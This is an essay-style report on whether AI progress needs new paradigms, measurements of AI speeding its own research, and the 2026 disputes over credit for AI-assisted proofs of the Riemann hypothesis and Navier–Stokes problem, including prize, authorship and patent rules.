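Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet, thinks the field now needs more than scale. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he sees 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and 2026 as the start of another age of research. LeCun argues that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, because a system also needs a model of how the world responds to its actions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed in October 2025 to the lack of continual learning. A person can remember what they are told at work and improve, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. He thought solving such problems would take about a decade.

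The best evidence that progress in AI needs new paradigms is how much data models require. People learn a language from perhaps a few hundred million words, while developers train models on trillions. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples in recent years, and thinks that developers have mostly given them wider and better data. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that developers pay other companies to build environments where models practice using a web browser or a spreadsheet, and argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn as people do. It might still make sense as a way to sell useful products in the meantime.

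People who doubt that AI needs new paradigms usually start with *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, only to be outperformed by general methods that used more computation for search and learning. On this view, when AI seems to need a new idea, it often just needs more computation. But Sutton has since criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from their own experience, and his essay's case for general methods is compatible with AI needing a new one.

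Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, better represents the case for scale. He has long held that the amount of computation, the data and a suitable training objective matter more than clever techniques. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes his 2025 guess that efficiency was improving about fourfold each year. Five years at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 1,000, even if no single step were large. That is more than the gain from the transformer in Gundlach's analysis.

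The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adds automation to this argument. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems first speed up ordinary programming and experiments. Thousands of copies then find larger improvements, including a new form of memory. The group therefore allows that AI may still need new ideas, but expects systems that are good at incremental work to find them. It disagrees with Karpathy mainly about who will find them and how soon.

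### Whether improvements already feed on themselves

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strongly AI speeds up its own development. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps getting faster without more people or chips. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- The first is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.
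- The second is the proportional increase in research effort when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Call it *x*.
- The third is the number of points that models gain when efficiency grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The estimate is 6.5.

The condition is therefore 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so each additional point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

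To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released by Anthropic in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If research as a whole had become four times as productive over those 16 points, the increase would be ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, and the product of the three quantities would be about 0.56. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

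An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold increase had come in the last eight points, it would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, but that the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with what its engineers said. If engineering takes half of research time and becomes four times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of only 1.6.

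A test from July 2026 suggests that AI agents may run out of incremental improvements quickly. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents' first improvements were cheaper, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This plateau is what one would expect of a system that quickly finds the easy improvements and then has no new direction to try, though the agents' results came from a single run and better models may get further.

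AI could also cause a brief spurt of progress. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half of the cost of training. If AI makes one of them almost free but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect faster progress where results are easy to check, as in making existing programs more efficient, than in designing architectures. They consider it plausible that agents will get better at optimising benchmarks while remaining weak at major breakthroughs. But they note that a system trying only to improve a benchmark might discover how to learn from much less data, which is one of the ideas that Karpathy and Patel think are missing.

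### Increments that become a paradigm later

Some advances look large only in retrospect. The transformer, for example, beat the best earlier system at translating into German by only two points. A commenter on the forum post *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* points out that the two large changes in Gundlach's analysis seemed smaller when researchers introduced them, and became more important as developers spent more on computation.

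The way researchers use language models has also changed in steps. In 2017 they usually trained a separate system for each task, such as translation or answering questions, and judged it by its score on that task. Now they train one general model and give it instructions in ordinary language. This shift changed which problems they work on and what they accept as a solution, so it is arguably a new paradigm in Kuhn's sense. But the shift took larger models, prompts with worked examples, training on human preferences and training with verifiable rewards, and no single paper brought it about. Laudan's account of piecemeal change fits this history better than Kuhn's account of revolutions.

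If paradigms in AI can change in this way, a system that only makes incremental improvements could contribute to a new paradigm, and perhaps produce one. But people can call almost any long series of improvements a new paradigm afterwards. Researchers could make the claim testable by recording their current assumptions, such as that weights stay fixed after training, that networks learn by gradual changes to their weights, and that models need to train on trillions of words. In five years, they could check which assumptions had changed and how much of the work behind those changes automated systems had done.

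Automated searches may also discard the increments that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. With the computation needed for one training run at the 2023 level, a search could test about a million designs using 10¹⁶ operations each, so there is a strong reason to run small tests and keep only the winners. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate the most important past advances. A search could reduce the problem by comparing how quickly candidates improve with size, as a researcher in 2005 could have done with neural networks, but only a large run could show whether the trend continues.

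## Who gets credit, and when a contribution is recognised as fundamental

If an automated search finds a successor to the transformer, people could credit the program, the staff who chose its goal, or the researchers whose papers it combined. They would also have to judge whether the design was fundamental, perhaps long before anyone had tested it at full scale. Both problems have already come up in mathematics, where several results in autumn 2026 led to arguments over credit.

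### Who did what

A discovery usually needs somebody to choose the problem, supply an approach, find the decisive step and understand the result. The table breaks down four cases this way. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa appear in two of them. They had spent years on a new strategy for fluid equations and belonged to neither AI project. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction.

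| Case | Problem | Approach | Decisive step | Understanding at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge | Claude, by Alpöge's account | Nobody's was complete |
| Euler equations with an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Language models, under the pair's direction | Partial |
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | OpenAI's staff | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, at least in part | OpenAI's agents | Unclear |
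| Masullo's Riemann manuscript | Masullo | Masullo | Apparently missing | Masullo's own |

The first row relies mainly on Alpöge's word. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by Off the Kuff, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The statement is more believable because it gives away some of his own credit, but he also works for the company that sells Claude. Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari defended Alpöge in a post described by Hindustan Times, arguing that he had found the proof and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. Conrad and Calegari agree about what Alpöge did but disagree about whether finding a proof is enough.

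Masullo avoided AI partly because he did not trust it with his ideas. Conrad explained that a model might produce a proof without giving due credit. The manuscript has since fared worse than Conrad's first assessment suggested. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument also rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so unless Masullo can prove that step independently, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

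### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of its work on the problem. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. After about 100 agents settled a question about the Euler equations, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the effort began.

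The rumour came from the work of Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout their project. In Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the drafts. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports that, by default, the company trains on what individual customers enter into Codex unless they opt out, but not on data from business accounts.

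The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the pair's unusual approach, but he wrote in his own statement that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, finds no evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the private drafts.

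A similar approach would be weak evidence of copying, because both teams could have found it in print. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had produced a singularity in a version of the Euler equations with an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining task was to produce a singularity with a smooth force. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they did not need anyone's drafts to learn the strategy. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

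The two sides also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says that OpenAI proposed he write up its Navier–Stokes result alone, without Alpöge's name. Sébastien Bubeck, who took part in the calls on OpenAI's behalf, denies asking for the name to be removed. OpenAI acknowledges the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force.

A similar question arose in biology that month, when Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

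### Prizes, authorship and patents

Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, said the institute's prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that it had not decided whether to reward Alpöge, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

The rules cover debts to earlier work. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and be generally accepted, and that at least two years must pass. The institute then considers whether the solution depends crucially on ideas that others had already published. If so, it can mention them in the citation or recommend that their author share the prize, so it could honour Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If it cannot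 settle the attribution, it can award nothing. Attribution has caused difficulty before. According to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Grigori Perelman, who solved the first of the seven problems, refused the money partly because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his success.

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint letter about AI on 11 September (Tao, 2026). They complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for "citing relevant previous work of others" (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*), and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". Timothy Gowers, also a medallist, did not sign and published an essay explaining why.

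Journals mostly refuse to list AI systems as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires every author to be accountable for the work and holds that a chatbot cannot be. Because the rule is about responsibility, it excludes a model from authorship even though the model may have had the best idea. The rule is also hard to apply to a proof like Alpöge's, because the only person who can be accountable for it does not fully understand it.

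Patent law directly addresses who had the idea. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that an inventor must be a person. Guidance issued by the US patent office in November 2025 treats AI as a tool and requires that a person conceived the invention. To conceive it, the person must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A scientist who set a goal and let a system find the design might fail this test, and then nobody could patent the result. The rule could matter a great deal in biology, because applications of a new enzyme system can be patented, unlike theorems.

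### What a record of the work could settle

People's memories of how they made a discovery are unreliable, as Dunbar found when he asked molecular biologists about analogies they had used in their meetings. US courts do not accept an inventor's unsupported word about when they had an idea, and look for evidence such as dated notebooks. When people work with a language model, the software can keep a similar record automatically by saving every prompt and answer.

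Such a record would settle some of the Navier–Stokes dispute by showing when OpenAI's staff sent the first prompt, whether they suggested the approach, and which papers the agents opened. Buckmaster says OpenAI's staff first told him that the model had received only the problem statement, then corrected this during the call as colleagues sent in more details. OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts.

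A complete record would be hard to use. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 700 years to read them all, so investigators would need another model to search the record. The company also controls the files. If it deposited a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's files with a third party, outsiders could detect later changes because the altered files would no longer match the fingerprint, but they could not detect files the company had left out from the start.

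The record also cannot show whether somebody's drafts influenced a model during training, because training spreads their effect over billions of weights. Developers could train a second model without the drafts and compare the two, but this would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. Logs also leave out whatever people never typed, and testimony is still the best evidence for that. Alpöge, for example, says that he had prepared for the Riemann hypothesis since his student days, and years of reading presumably influenced his choice of approach.

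Saved prompts allow a test that is impossible with human collaborators. Researchers could restart the same version of Claude from just before it proposed the length of its chain of theta lifts, 50 times with Alpöge's preceding messages and 50 times without them. If Claude proposed that length in 40 runs with the messages and in none without, his guidance was essential, but if it did so in 40 runs either way, he contributed little to that step. The test is practical only for short stretches of work because long ones are expensive to rerun. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's estimate that an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes would have cost a customer $15 million.

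### How long recognition takes

Knowing who deserves credit for a result does not reveal whether it is fundamental. Qing Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied how late recognition can come in 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real figures fell below the line:

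*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ)/max(1, *c*ₜ).

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line in year *t*, *c*ₜ is the number of citations in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the year with the most citations. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years scores 0. A paper with no citations until year ten, when it gets 20, scores 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90.

The scores formed a continuous range with no clear gap between papers recognised late and the rest, so delayed recognition is not a rare exception. Many of the papers eventually became important outside the field they had appeared in. One high scorer was the 1935 paper on quantum entanglement by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, whose citations took off only in the 1990s. Einstein was already world-famous, so obscurity cannot explain the delay. But most uncited papers stay uncited, so early neglect is not a sign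 of importance.

The delay may also depend on who leads a field. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields and people who had never worked with them published more, relative to similar fields whose leaders lived. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader. This reluctance would not stop an AI model from proposing a new idea, but it would still affect the researchers who would have to take the idea up.

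### Ideas that nobody can read

A neglected paper gains recognition when somebody reads it and finds an idea they need. A physicist in 1994 could read Einstein's paper from 1935. Nobody can read through 17 million lines of Lean this way, and a search finds only the terms the searcher already knows. A mathematician might reinvent an idea from the proof and never learn that it was there. Similarly, engineers can measure how well a machine-designed gravitational-wave detector performs, but they cannot apply its principle to another instrument until somebody works out what it is.

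AI can also shorten this delay. According to McBurnett, within ten days of the Riemann announcement Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude under his direction, that lists the steps still accepted without verification. Three AI systems wrote Michael Rubinstein's longer account. If one of these explanations makes a hidden idea useful, people will again have to divide the credit between whoever found the idea and whoever explained it.

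Tao has argued for giving more credit for "proof digestion", which includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he said that mathematicians should care more about this and less about being first. Pavel Etingof, who consults for Anthropic, and Slava Gerovitch, both of MIT, compare credit for proofs to gold in a city where visitors can make it from other metals. The gold stops working as money once it is no longer scarce.

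### The prediction of lasting disagreement

*We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, predicted that experts would disagree about what counts as a discovery by AI. According to the commentary, a discovery looks like an ideal test of intelligence because a new prediction cannot come straight from the training data and an experiment can confirm it objectively. The most convincing case would be a new concept that people could understand once someone explained it, and then build on.

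But the commentary argues that correct new results are easy to produce, for example by chaining together a few known facts, while important ones are hard to find, and that researchers judge importance partly by beauty and fashion. It therefore predicted that some experts would call AI's ideas groundbreaking, others would call them obvious, and outsiders would be unable to tell who was right. It also predicted that as researchers passed ideas back and forth with models, it would become hard to say how much credit the model deserved.

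The prediction about credit has held up well, but the one about importance has not, at least for the most famous results. Mathematicians had declared the Riemann hypothesis important long before a machine proved it, and Lean removed most of the doubt about correctness within a day. But a new paradigm often answers a question that nobody had listed as an open problem, so there would be no prior agreement about its importance, and the commentary's argument fully applies.

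Mathematics may have a faster measure than citations. A Lean file identifies every definition that a proof uses, so anyone could count how many later proofs of unrelated theorems use a definition from Alpöge and Claude's argument. The count would have to exclude proofs that a company generated in bulk to raise it. The count might also miss the original source, because mathematicians are more likely to reuse a definition from a later, cleaner version of the proof.
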